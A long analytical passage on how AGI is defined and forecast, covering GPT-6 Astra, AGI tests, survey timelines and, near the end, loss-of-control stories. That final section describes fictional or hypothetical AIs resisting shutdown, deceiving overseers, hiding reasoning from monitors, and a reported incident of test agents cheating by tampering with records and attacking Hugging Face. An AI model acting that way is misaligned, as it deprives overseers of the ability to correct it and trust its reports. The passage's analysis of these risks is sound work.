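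The look-up table shows that behaviour can't be the definition of intelligence, but it is a poor explanation of any real system. A table with a reply to every possible 100-character message made of lower-case letters and spaces would need about 10¹⁴³ entries, while the visible universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. A language model is far smaller than such a table, so it has to work out most of its replies. Maudlin accepts that the table is impossibly large but says language models prove that an unintelligent system can give good answers without being that large. This argument assumes that language models are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute.

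In *AI and the human mind*, a reply in *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) argues that Chen and colleagues wrongly treat people and language models as two similar black boxes. In Vannacci's view, nobody fully understands how the mind produces behaviour, so intelligence is the only explanation available. But engineers built language models and know that they work by predicting tokens, which Vannacci considers a sufficient explanation of the models' behaviour. Vannacci would accept that a system is AGI only if it did something that its known mechanism couldn't fully account for.

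No machine could meet this standard, because a machine's mechanism produces everything it does. If neuroscientists one day explained the brain completely, Vannacci's reasoning would also imply, strangely, that intelligence had never been needed to explain what people do. Knowing that a model predicts tokens explains very little about how it finds a proof, just as knowing that evolution favours reproduction doesn't explain how a person finds one. As Leon Bergen says in Johnson's account, engineers have built very capable systems without understanding why they succeeded.

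But Vannacci and Maudlin are right that a system's history matters, because practice on similar questions may explain a high score just as well as general ability does. An examiner would likewise discount the marks of a student who had seen the exam beforehand.

### Bodies, goals and mistakes

Critics also say that general intelligence requires a body. Chen and colleagues answer that people would call an alien intelligent even if they knew it only by radio, and that Stephen Hawking's disability did not reduce his intelligence. But Hawking had the normal use of his body while growing up, so his case shows only that a person can keep general intelligence without moving much, not that a system can acquire it without ever having had a body. Language models are better evidence, since they learned a great deal of mathematics and law without a body. Daniel Story, commenting on Daily Nous, objects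 that Chen and colleagues call the demand for a body human-centred even though their own definition of AGI uses human abilities as its standard.

On goals, they answer that an oracle that replies only when asked could still be intelligent. That is reasonable for intelligence in general, but it works less well for their own definition, because some of the cognitive tasks people do involve noticing, without being asked, that something needs doing.

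On slow learning, they point out that a chess master who took ten years to reach a given strength plays just as well as one who took a year. But Chollet defines intelligence by how efficiently a system learns, so by his standard the faster learner is more intelligent.

They also reply that people, like language models, have false memories and state them confidently. But a good professor can usually say which topics they are less sure of, and models are worse at this. The testing company Artificial Analysis measured a hallucination rate of 51% for GPT-6 Astra, down from 92% for its predecessor, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*.

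The comment makes a good case against expecting more from machines than from people. Its weakest point is step 3, because none of the three tiers tests whether a system can remember what happened last week. GPT-5 scored zero for storing new memories, and a person who can't store them needs lifelong care. The blog post *Turing cycles* reaches a similar view by a different argument. It describes human-level intelligence as many interrelated abilities, so the question in the comment's title has no single answer.

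### "Welcome to the AGI era"

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended a press briefing on GPT-6 Astra by saying "Welcome to the AGI era." According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), Brockman personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* notes that the company's launch materials did not formally claim AGI.

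Brockman had been vaguer in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, which was recorded before the launch. He described AGI as "almost this blurry thing" and said OpenAI had once expected a moment that everyone would recognise, but it never came. He thought that Astra, its predecessor or its successor would "cross most people's AGI threshold". He also said it doesn't matter whether a system stores memories in its weights or in written notes, as long as it can learn and adapt to what its user needs.

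Three days after the briefing, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived" and credited Astra. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist called for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns the same day.

Huang did not define AGI in the post. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, reports that in March he had described it as the ability to create a $1 billion company. He had a modest company in mind, such as one with a briefly popular app. According to R&D World, he put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at 0%. The analyst Gil Luria told Roytburg that even the $1 billion standard would remain hypothetical until an agent, or one person with an AI model, built such a business.

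Gary Marcus replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", and pointed out that Huang had a financial interest, since OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips. That interest is a reason to check the claim carefully, but it doesn't make the claim false. The lack of a definition is a more serious problem, because nobody can check a claim without knowing what would count against it.

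Other observers also disagreed about Astra. The research firm Forrester partly agreed with Huang in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*. Its analysts based their verdict on Astra's learning, collaboration and tool-building, though they conceded that its learning lasts for only one session and that it collaborates unreliably. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales told Information Age he was very confident that there were trivial things an eight-year-old could do and Astra couldn't.

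Astra's results were also more mixed than the launch suggested. Live Science reports that it scored 61 on Artificial Analysis's combined index, the same as its predecessor, and fell in the rankings on a test of workplace tasks. Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* notes that OpenAI published no Astra score on GDPval, its own test of economically valuable work.

### Which tests Astra had taken

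A week after the launch, the AGI Society compared Astra's published results with tests for general intelligence that researchers had proposed over several decades. It began by noting that no empirical test of AGI is generally accepted.

Astra was tested directly on some of the newer tests. It did extremely well on the hardest FrontierMath problems and, when it could keep its private reasoning, on the games of ARC-AGI-3. It scored lower on practical work, with 72.6% on operating a computer (OSWorld 2.0), 59.3% on office tasks (Agents' Last Exam), and 41.4% on multi-step business processes (AutomationBench).

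The AGI Society could cite only results from earlier GPT models for the imitation game and the Lovelace Test. Astra would probably pass the imitation game with a suitable persona, but GPT-4o's 21% shows that a capable model can fail it. In the Lovelace Test, a machine has to create something that its designers can't explain from how they built it. This is hard to apply to any neural network, because engineers can repeat every calculation behind an output but often can't say why the result is good or bad. The verdict therefore depends on what counts as an explanation.

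Several older proposals require a machine to act in the world. In the coffee test, named after Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, a robot must enter an unfamiliar home and make a cup of coffee. In the Robot Student Test, a machine must enrol at a university and earn a degree as a human student would. Nils Nilsson's employment test measures the share of human jobs that machines can do acceptably. Astra's published results covered reasoning, software, science and office work, so they provided no evidence about the coffee test and covered only part of the employment test.

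Diario TI's *¿Es GPT-6 Astra una AGI?* reports that the AGI Society concluded the evidence did not yet show that Astra was AGI. However, nobody has run some of the tests for AGI on Astra, so it has not failed them. It might pass some of these, and it would need a robot before it could take others.

The AGI Society also kept Astra's achievements separate from those of other systems. Within days of Brockman's and Huang's statements, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. An internal model more capable than Astra had found the proof, and Astra then put it into a form that a computer could check. Generality means that one system can do many things, so Astra's work on checking the proof counts toward its generality, but the other model's discovery does not.

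The rule also applies to failures. The economist Basil Halperin told Roytburg that AI had "absolutely" not reached AGI, and described spending three hours supervising a model while it moved his old playlists to Spotify. But the model was GPT-5.6, so his experience is weak evidence about Astra.

### The ten tasks of Marcus and Brundage

When Marcus answered Huang, he referred to a bet he had made in December 2024 with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists ten tasks, and the two men agree that doing eight of them would be strong evidence that AI had become general. Marcus gives $2,000 to charity if AI can do eight by the end of 2027, and Brundage gives $20,000 if it can't. At those odds, Brundage should take the bet only if he is at least 91% sure of winning.

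A panel of judges will decide. Each task may use about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work. Engineers may adapt a system to a task to some degree, but ten completely separate systems wouldn't count.

Nobody appears to have published a count of the tasks AI can do. The table compares each claim with the evidence available by early December 2026.

| Task | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
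| Follow a new film, know when to laugh, and summarise it without spoilers | No clear result | Open |
| Answer questions about the characters and plot of a new novel | Models find details in long texts well, but this also requires reading between the lines | Open |
| Write short biographies and obituaries of newspaper quality without inventing facts | Models still invent facts, though checking sources helps | Open |
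| Learn almost any new video game within hours | Astra finished nearly all the ARC-AGI-3 games, but these are simple and turn-based | Strong case |
| Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | Astra scored 8.6% on a benchmark of legal work | Open |
| Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description | Models write long programs, but not reliably without bugs | Open |
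| Write Pulitzer-calibre books | No known example | Open |
| Write Oscar-calibre screenplays | No known example | Open |
| Make Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries | AI has proved several famous theorems | Strong case |
| Turn written mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check | Claude agents did this for Fermat's Last Theorem | Met |

On this reading, AI has completed one task, and there is a strong case that it has completed two more. The case for scientific discovery depends on whether the judges count mathematics as science and whether proving a conjecture that most experts already believed shifts a paradigm. The remaining seven are open, though current systems may be able to complete some of them if someone spends the permitted time and money. Marcus predicted that no single system would complete more than four by the end of 2025, according to *2025 in AI predictions*.

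Forrester objects that several of the tasks look more like superintelligence than AGI, and the scoring supports his objection. Marcus and Brundage designed four tasks for ordinary adults, two for experts and four for the most accomplished people alive. Someone who completed the first six would still need two of the last four. AI can already do one of those four, turning proofs into checkable form, so it would also need to produce prize-winning books, screenplays or discoveries. Hardly any person could pass. Passing would therefore be good evidence of AGI, but failing wouldn't show that a system is less general than a well-educated adult, which is the standard in the definition that Marcus helped Hendrycks and colleagues write.

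### Four definitions applied to Astra

*GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site Huxiu, argues that the dispute proves AGI hasn't arrived, because everyone would agree if it had. That doesn't follow, because two people can agree about everything Astra has done and still disagree about whether it is AGI, if one judges AGI by how well a system answers questions and the other by how much paid work it can do alone.

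The table applies four definitions to Astra. The verdict under the ten-ability definition could change if notes counted as memory, though someone would still have to test the other nine abilities. The verdict under the Charter's definition could change if Astra's successors completed most paid projects without supervision.

| Definition | What it requires | Evidence about Astra | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
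| Chen and colleagues | Broad ability at a human level, judged by behaviour | Weaker models had already met the standard in their view | AGI |
| ARC Prize | Learning any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person | Matched people on unfamiliar games, but these have fixed rules and clear goals | Not shown |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Full marks on ten abilities | No published total; at most 90% if notes don't count as long-term memory | Not AGI on a strict reading |
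| OpenAI's Charter | Outperforming people at most economically valuable work, with high autonomy | Matched professionals on about 21% of freelance projects | Not AGI |

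## How forecasts change with the definition

The definition of AGI also affects when people expect it to arrive. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports an autumn 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had recently published in leading AI conferences or journals. Two of the survey's questions asked about nearly the same event, but the forecast dates were 69 years apart.

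### Every task and every occupation

One question was about "high-level machine intelligence", which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The other was about "full automation of labor", which is reached when unaided machines meet the same standard for every occupation. For both, Grace and colleagues told respondents to ignore work for which being human is itself an advantage, such as jury service, and to "think feasibility, not adoption".

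Grace and colleagues put the questions to different random groups of respondents. They turned each person's answers into a curve of probability over time and averaged the curves. The average reached 50% in 2047 for all tasks and in 2116 for all occupations.

If forecasters read both questions literally, they shouldn't date full automation of labour later than the point when machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. A surgeon's job consists of tasks such as reading scans, deciding who needs an operation and operating. Machines that can do every task, including coordinating the others, can do the surgeon's job. Full automation of labour could come first, because people do many tasks that aren't part of any occupation.

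The gap has appeared in every round of the survey. The 2016 figures come from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). The December 2024 figures, which AI Impacts published only in September 2026, come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

| Survey | 50% chance for all tasks | 50% chance for all occupations | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
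| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

### Possible reasons for the gap

Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap, but they suggest several possibilities. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume no major disruption to science, so those who answered about occupations may have allowed for wars or other disasters. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) gives the raw answers, in which respondents put the average chance of success within ten years at 18% for all tasks and 6% for all occupations. Disasters would have to prevent two thirds of the successes expected in that decade to account for the difference, so allowing for them can't explain much of it.

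Respondents may also have thought of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks". But they expected machines to be able to install the wiring in a new house by about 2040, so physical work alone is unlikely to explain the 2116 date.

Alternatively, respondents may have ignored the instruction and predicted when employers would actually use the machines. In *AI Impacts Survey*, thezvi notes that the gap would make sense if respondents expected people to bar AI from at least one job. This may well explain some of the late answers.

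The order of the questions probably matters too. Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, then named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. This would have drawn their attention to the hardest cases. The other group didn't have to name the hardest task, so they may have read "every task" as "most tasks I can think of".

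Their other answers support this reading. In the 2023 survey, the 50% date for solving a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2050, three years after the date for every task. This suggests that many respondents weren't thinking of the hardest intellectual work when they answered about every task, although the two answers don't strictly conflict, because human workers hardly ever solve such problems either. Researchers could test this by asking a random half of respondents to name the hardest task first.

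Forecasts for even a single event can change with how the question is asked. Half of the respondents gave a year for each of three probabilities, and the other half gave a probability for each of three years. For all tasks, the 50% point was 17 years away with the first method and 34 years away with the second.

The averages also hide strong disagreement. Adamczewski found that, for the years 2080 and 2100, one large group thought full automation of labour almost impossible and another thought it almost certain. Perhaps few people expect a date near 2116. Adamczewski combined the answers to both questions, used medians instead of averages, and got a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. He recommends quoting the range instead of the middle year.

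### Two Metaculus questions

Questions with detailed criteria should leave less room for interpretation. Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast events, has one question about the first "weakly general" AI and another about the first "general" AI. Each requires one system to meet four criteria.

| Question | Criterion | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Weakly general | Pass a text-only Turing test like that of the Loebner Silver Prize | GPT-4.5 passed a five-minute test, but under different rules |
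| Weakly general | Score 90% on hard questions about what a pronoun refers to | Almost certainly met; GPT-3 came close in 2020 |
| Weakly general | Reach the 75th percentile in SAT mathematics from images of the pages, after training on fewer than ten SAT papers | Score met; the limit on training is very hard to verify |
| Weakly general | Explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* within 100 hours of play | No well-known demonstration by a general model |
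| General | Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, against judges who try to expose it | No well-known demonstration |
| General | Control a robot that assembles a detailed model Ferrari from written instructions | No well-known demonstration |
| General | Average 90% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, with at least 75% in each | Average met; the minimum is uncertain |
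| General | Solve 90% of the interview-level programming problems in the APPS benchmark at the first attempt | Probably within reach, but companies rarely report it |

A system could fail some of these criteria for reasons unrelated to ability. In *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), Aryo Gema and colleagues reported errors in 57% of the virology questions they checked, so a system that knew virology perfectly might miss the 75% minimum.

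Under Metaculus' *When will the first artificial general intelligence system be devised*, a demonstration or a credible statement from the developers can settle the weakly general question. Current models already have most of the necessary skills, so a forecast for it is partly a guess about when someone will test a single system for all of them. The other question depends more on robotics, which has advanced less than mathematics or programming.

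The median forecasts for both weakly general AI and general AI moved later, then earlier. On Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, the median was October 2027 in about early 2025, June 2028 by about June 2026, and September 2027 in a later reading taken between July and October. For general AI, the median was July 2032 in early 2025, September 2032 in March 2026, and November 2030 in the later reading, when the middle half of forecasts ran from March 2028 to October 2036.

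Metaculus also asks how long after weakly general AI the first superintelligence will appear, and the median answer is 28 months. Added to the median date for weakly general AI, September 2027, this gives January 2030, ten months before the median date for general AI. Medians don't add exactly, and far fewer people answered the superintelligence question. Still, the likely reason for the odd order is that Metaculus's definition of general AI requires a system to assemble a model car, and its definition of superintelligence doesn't.

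### How recent forecasts did

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of AI forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, as what they predicted for six months ahead typically took six to 18 months.

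- **FrontierMath.** In August 2025 Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on this mathematics benchmark by the end of 2026, which was higher than most forecasts. Models reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.
- **Revenue.** Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, judging by their current rate of sales. The figure had already reached $100 billion by July.

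The forecasts were most wrong about famous open problems in mathematics. In the December 2024 survey of researchers, the median date for AI to solve one was about 2054, but OpenAI announced an AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026. Todd had given a 7% chance of such a result by the end of 2027. Even *AI 2027*, a scenario Todd considers especially aggressive, forecast annual revenue of $38 billion for the leading AI company in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion.

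This record is a good reason to distrust very late dates for what AI can do. But many of the errors have the same cause, which is that forecasters didn't know whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last. Most of them, including Todd, correctly expected little effect on employment or economic output by now. So their forecasts could be too late for mathematics but not for the automation of every job.

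### What people are forecasting now

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has made one of the earliest forecasts. The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI's Next Leap* quotes his November 2026 prediction of AIs "at least as good as the best human experts in every field" by 2030. Buntz's *As AI bubble talk grows, Dwarkesh Patel predicts recursive self-improvement* reports that Patel expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. In July 2025 he gave a 60% chance of AGI by 2040, according to the Limitless Podcast.

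On the Dwarkesh Podcast in April 2025, Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the automation company Mechanize, expected AGI to take another three decades. In "AI researchers debate what we should do next" (Dwarkesh Patel, November 2026), he gave a median forecast of 2040 for full automation.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes a survey of a standing panel in April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and a median date of 2050 if that happens. Including the 20% chance that it doesn't happen moves the median date to about 2057. By then the conditional chance, which the experts put at 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, would be about 62.5%, making the overall chance 50% (0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5).

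Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports an October 2026 poll of 103 AI researchers by the news site Cybernews. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, the blogger Scott Alexander gives dates for AI that could do most office jobs.

| Forecaster | Exact event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Patel | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | by 2030 |
| Alexander | AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | median 2034 |
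| Erdil | Full automation | median 2040 |
| Expert panel | A commercial system that beats 90th-percentile professionals at 90% or more of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for at most five times the cost of human labour | median 2050, if before 2100 |
| Cybernews poll | AI at least equal to a well-trained person on a wide range of intellectual tasks, including ones it wasn't trained for | 22% say it exists; 66% say it exists or will within about five years |

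Some of these forecasts differ because they predict different events. The Cybernews definition requires a system to equal one well-trained person, whereas the panel's requires it to beat strong professionals in every desk job. A researcher could consistently believe that the first already exists and the second is 20 years away. Similarly, *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that 39% of US adults expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, but only 5% of US workers expect it to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then.

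Forecasts also differ because forecasters expect AI to improve at different rates. Patel's date is 20 years earlier than the panel's, even though the event he forecasts is harder in most respects, because a system as good as the best expert in every field would also beat the 90th percentile. The panel's limit on cost could explain some of the gap, and its experts answered before the mathematical results of September, but most of it must come from different expectations about progress.

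Patel and Erdil disagree in both ways. Full automation may require robots and other physical equipment, which could explain why Erdil's date is later. But he also gave only about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, would produce systems better than any human expert before 2029. This event is close to the one Patel forecast, although it covers only one way of producing such systems and has an earlier deadline.

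Disagreement about progress is easiest to see when forecasters predict the same event. *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* describes Erdil and his then colleague Matthew Barnett forecasting when AI would drive substantial economic growth. Erdil expected it to take at least 30 to 35 years and Barnett 10 to 15, mainly because they disagreed about how hard it is to build systems that can act independently. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports similar disagreement about an even more clearly defined event. In 2025, a quarter of experts gave an 81% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, while another quarter gave 30%.

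### Restating a forecast

Alexander's forecast shows how to convert a date from one definition to another, because he separates what AI could do from what it will be doing. Suppose someone wants to know when AI will actually do half of all knowledge-work jobs:

1. **Start with the original event.** Alexander gives a 50% chance that AI will be able to do 90% of these jobs by 2034.
2. **Find what the new event adds.** Companies have to adopt the system, train it for particular jobs and satisfy regulators.
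3. **Estimate the extra time.** Alexander gives a 50% chance that this takes less than ten years and a 25% chance that it takes less than three.
4. **Combine the two.** Adding the medians gives about 2044.

The combined median is probably somewhat later than 2044, because either stage could take decades longer than expected but can't be shorter than zero. The delay is also very uncertain. Alexander notes that personal computers took about 20 years to go from being invaluable for most jobs to being used in most of them, while AI has so far spread faster. With the same forecast of AI's abilities, a 20-year delay would put the date at about 2054.

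## Stories of losing control of AI and their effect on these claims

Forecasts of AGI get much of their attention because of a story in which people build a machine more capable than they are, it pursues something they don't want, and they can't correct it or switch it off. Researchers call this loss of control. The story is older than any system that could make it happen, and it has influenced both the people who build AI and the people who doubt them.

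### From Good to Yudkowsky and Soares

The mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, gave the argument its standard form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of these activities, so the machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He thought the machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. He found it curious that hardly anyone made this point outside science fiction.

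Stanley Kubrick consulted Good for the film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968). Its spaceship computer, HAL 9000, wrongly reports a fault, then kills most of the crew after learning that two astronauts may disconnect it. In the *Terminator* films, the American military computer Skynet starts a nuclear war when its operators try to shut it down. Both machines resist being switched off, but HAL never improves itself. In Arthur C. Clarke's novel, HAL breaks down because it has conflicting orders to report accurately and to hide the mission's purpose.

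In a 2003 paper, the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a superintelligence that harms people without malice. Its only goal is to make paperclips, so it turns the Earth, and then parts of space, into paperclip factories, using the materials people need to live. It also has a reason to prevent its own shutdown, because it couldn't make paperclips while switched off. Bostrom later argued that almost any goal gives a capable system reasons to stay on and gather resources. The example shows what such a goal could lead to, but it doesn't show that training would produce one.

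In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that training could produce a system with goals only loosely related to what its trainers rewarded. Companies adjust a network's weights until its outputs score well, but nobody chooses the preferences that result. They compare this to evolution, which favoured ancestors who sought out energy-rich food but produced people who invented calorie-free sweeteners. This is a good reason to expect surprises, but it doesn't show that the surprises would be fatal. Yudkowsky and Soares would also need to show that a superintelligence would have no use for people and would be impossible to stop.

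### Four claims in one plot

The usual story combines four claims:

1. **Broad ability.** A system matches or exceeds people at most kinds of thinking.
2. **Self-improvement.** It speeds up the research that produces better systems.
3. **Unwanted goals.** It pursues something its makers didn't intend.
4. **Escape from correction.** It can keep doing so when people try to stop it.

The probability of the whole story is the product of the probabilities of its parts, each estimated assuming the earlier parts have happened. Someone who gives the four claims 80%, 60%, 50% and 40% should give the story a little under 10%, while someone who gives each claim 90% should give it 66%. Two people can therefore differ greatly about the outcome without disagreeing much about any single step. The product covers only this route to losing control, and people could also lose control of a system that never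 improved itself or one with a narrow range of skills.

### *AI 2027*

The most detailed recent version is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a month-by-month scenario published that April. Daniel Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher, and his co-authors include the forecaster Eli Lifland and the blogger Scott Alexander. They tested their ideas in about 25 role-playing exercises and took comments from more than 100 people. According to *AI 2027 vs. Reality*, the scenario had nearly a million visits, and US Vice President JD Vance reportedly read it.

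A fictional American company, OpenBrain, trains its models mainly to help with AI research. The last column of the table gives the speed of progress in algorithms, which are the methods for getting more ability from the same chips. At 1.5 times normal speed, a week's work with AI achieves as much as a week and a half without it.

| Date in the scenario | System | What it has to be able to do | Speed of progress |
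|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | Solve well-specified coding problems under careful management | 1.5 times normal |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | Nearly match the best research engineers, and choose experiments as well as a scientist at the company's 25th percentile | 3 times |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | Do the coding in AI research as well as the best person, but faster and more cheaply | 4 times |
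| June 2027 | Agent-3 after more training | Do most of the research, while people supply some judgement and planning | 10 times |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | Exceed every person at AI research | 50 times |

In the scenario, the supply of chips for experiments limits how much AI coders speed up research. In March, OpenBrain has the equivalent of 50,000 copies of the best human coder, each working at 30 times human speed, but research goes only four times as fast. Better algorithms account for about half of normal AI progress and more computing power for the rest, so when research becomes ten times as fast in June, overall progress becomes about five times as fast. The scenario reaches superintelligence by December.

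The unwanted goals come from training. OpenBrain rewards its models mostly for succeeding at difficult tasks. It also rewards honesty, but only where it can tell honest answers from those that just look honest. Agent-3 flatters users and hides failures, but it doesn't plot against anyone. Agent-4 treats the company's rules much as a profit-seeking chief executive treats regulations. It wants to continue its research, gain influence and avoid being shut down, and it hardly cares what people want.

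In the story, researchers struggle to notice the models' unwanted goals because the models have stopped reasoning in English. A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens passes itself less than 17 bits of information with each token it writes. From Agent-3 onward, the models in the story instead pass themselves long lists of numbers, which can hold over 1,000 times as much information but can't be read directly by anyone. Kokotajlo and colleagues acknowledge that if the real systems still reason in readable English, unwanted goals will be much easier to notice, and the story should be more optimistic.

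OpenBrain then catches Agent-4 working against it, and the scenario splits into two endings. In the "race" ending, the company carries on because it fears losing to China. Agent-4 designs a successor loyal to itself, which wins the trust of the government, gains control of factories and weapons, and kills nearly everyone in 2030. In the "slowdown" ending, the company isolates Agent-4, shuts it down, and builds successors whose reasoning people can read. These become superintelligent but remain under control. The escape therefore requires persuasion, long-term deception and influence over physical industry, none of which appears in the table.

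### Research ability, generality and goals

The early steps of *AI 2027* don't need AGI. A system that is superhuman at the coding in AI research could still be unable to run a shop or follow a film. Lifland told Lawfare that such a coder would by itself raise research productivity significantly. If that research then produced better ways to train models on everything else, generality would result from self-improvement rather than being needed to start it.

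A narrow system might not achieve much. In the scenario, superhuman coding speeds up research only from three times the normal rate to four. The larger gains require judging which ideas are worth testing, a skill that is harder to train because results arrive slowly. A system that could make those judgements and direct thousands of copies of itself would probably have many other skills. A system that could only do research would also be poorly equipped to deceive a government.

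In *AI 2027*, a general AI does not necessarily have unwanted goals. In July 2027, OpenBrain releases a cheaper version of Agent-3 to the public and announces that it has achieved AGI. That model is dangerous mainly because terrorists could use it to design a biological weapon, and it has no plan to take over. In the slowdown ending, even superintelligence does what its overseers want. Kokotajlo and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have no agreed theory of which goals training produces, and say they chose one possibility to make the story concrete.

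An announcement that AGI has arrived is therefore weak evidence that people are about to lose control of AI, and a list of things AI still can't do is weak evidence of safety unless the list includes AI research.

### What the authors changed

Kokotajlo and colleagues have since moved their forecasts later. In July 2025 they added a note that revisions had made their median date for a superhuman coder a year and a half later. In November they explained that 2027 had been their most likely year at publication, while their median dates for AGI were somewhat later. Lifland's median for the superhuman coder, for example, had been 2030. In December they corrected an incorrectly generated graph of AI's progress. They also released a new model that put the full automation of coding about three years later than the old one, mainly because it assumed that AI would speed up research less before that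 point.

Lifland defended the level of detail in *AI 2027* on the podcast AXRP (AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026)). A vague forecast is more likely to be true, but working through one specific sequence can be useful even if that sequence is unlikely. Many readers also took the title as a simple prediction, though the most likely year can be earlier than the median. If someone gives 2027 a 20% chance, every other year less, and 2030 or later half the total probability, then 2027 is the most likely year, but AGI will probably arrive after it.

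In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and colleagues expected that by March 2027, if progress kept accelerating, AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a skilled person years. In May 2026, METR reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had that success rate on tasks that take 70 minutes. That length would have to double nearly 11 times to reach a working year. At one doubling every four months, the rate since 2024 that *AI 2027* cites, this would take until about the end of 2029. Newer models manage longer tasks, so this estimate may be too late, but meeting the original date now requires very fast progress.

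The scenario was more accurate about video games. Its fictional Agent-1 of early 2026 is bad at games it hasn't played before, and the leading real models did very badly on the games in ARC-AGI-3 that March. By September they had nearly mastered them, which was faster than the scenario required.

### A date on which the machine wakes up

Films have encouraged people to imagine AGI as a single event. Musser notes that both HAL and Skynet have exact start dates. HAL went into operation on 12 January 1992, and Skynet became "a new order of intelligence" on 29 August 1997. OpenAI once expected such a moment too, but even the *AI 2027* scenario doesn't include one. Its fictional company, OpenBrain, updates its model's weights every day from January 2027, so no particular version marks the change.

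Stories of losing control of AI also affect how people describe real events. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on computer security cheated to get a better mark. According to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026), they tampered with records and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. In *The Rise and Fall of the Artificial State*, the journalist Chris Hedges described the same event as a swarm of more than 1,000 AI systems escaping and developing its own goals. Infobae's version is alarming too, but the fault in it is different. Agents that cheat on a test are still pursuing the score they were trained to pursue, so a company that looked only for signs of rebellion could miss the problem.

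Some philosophical critics think the argument depends on AI becoming conscious. Yudkowsky and Soares consider it a matter of vocabulary whether the chess program Stockfish "wants" to win, but The Hinternet's *Consciousness Still Matters* argues that whether a machine really wants anything affects what it will do. Yudkowsky and Soares are right about chess, because anyone can predict that Stockfish will defend its king without knowing whether it experiences anything. But Stockfish pursues nothing outside the game and never resists being switched off. Stories of losing control require a system whose goals extend beyond its assigned task, and agents such as the ones OpenAI tested provide better evidence on that than chess does.

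### Founders who believed the story

Several people started AI companies partly because they took the danger seriously. In February 2015, Sam Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. That May, he told Elon Musk in an email that people almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. The email became public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which the two men had helped found before the end of 2015.

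Altman wrote in a 2023 post that Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding when few investors took the idea seriously, and been critical to the decision to start OpenAI. Yudkowsky had spent two decades warning against such work. The Contrarian's *The Other AIs* adds that Altman's Twitter profile once read "eliezer yudkowsky fan fiction account", partly a joke about Yudkowsky's long Harry Potter story.

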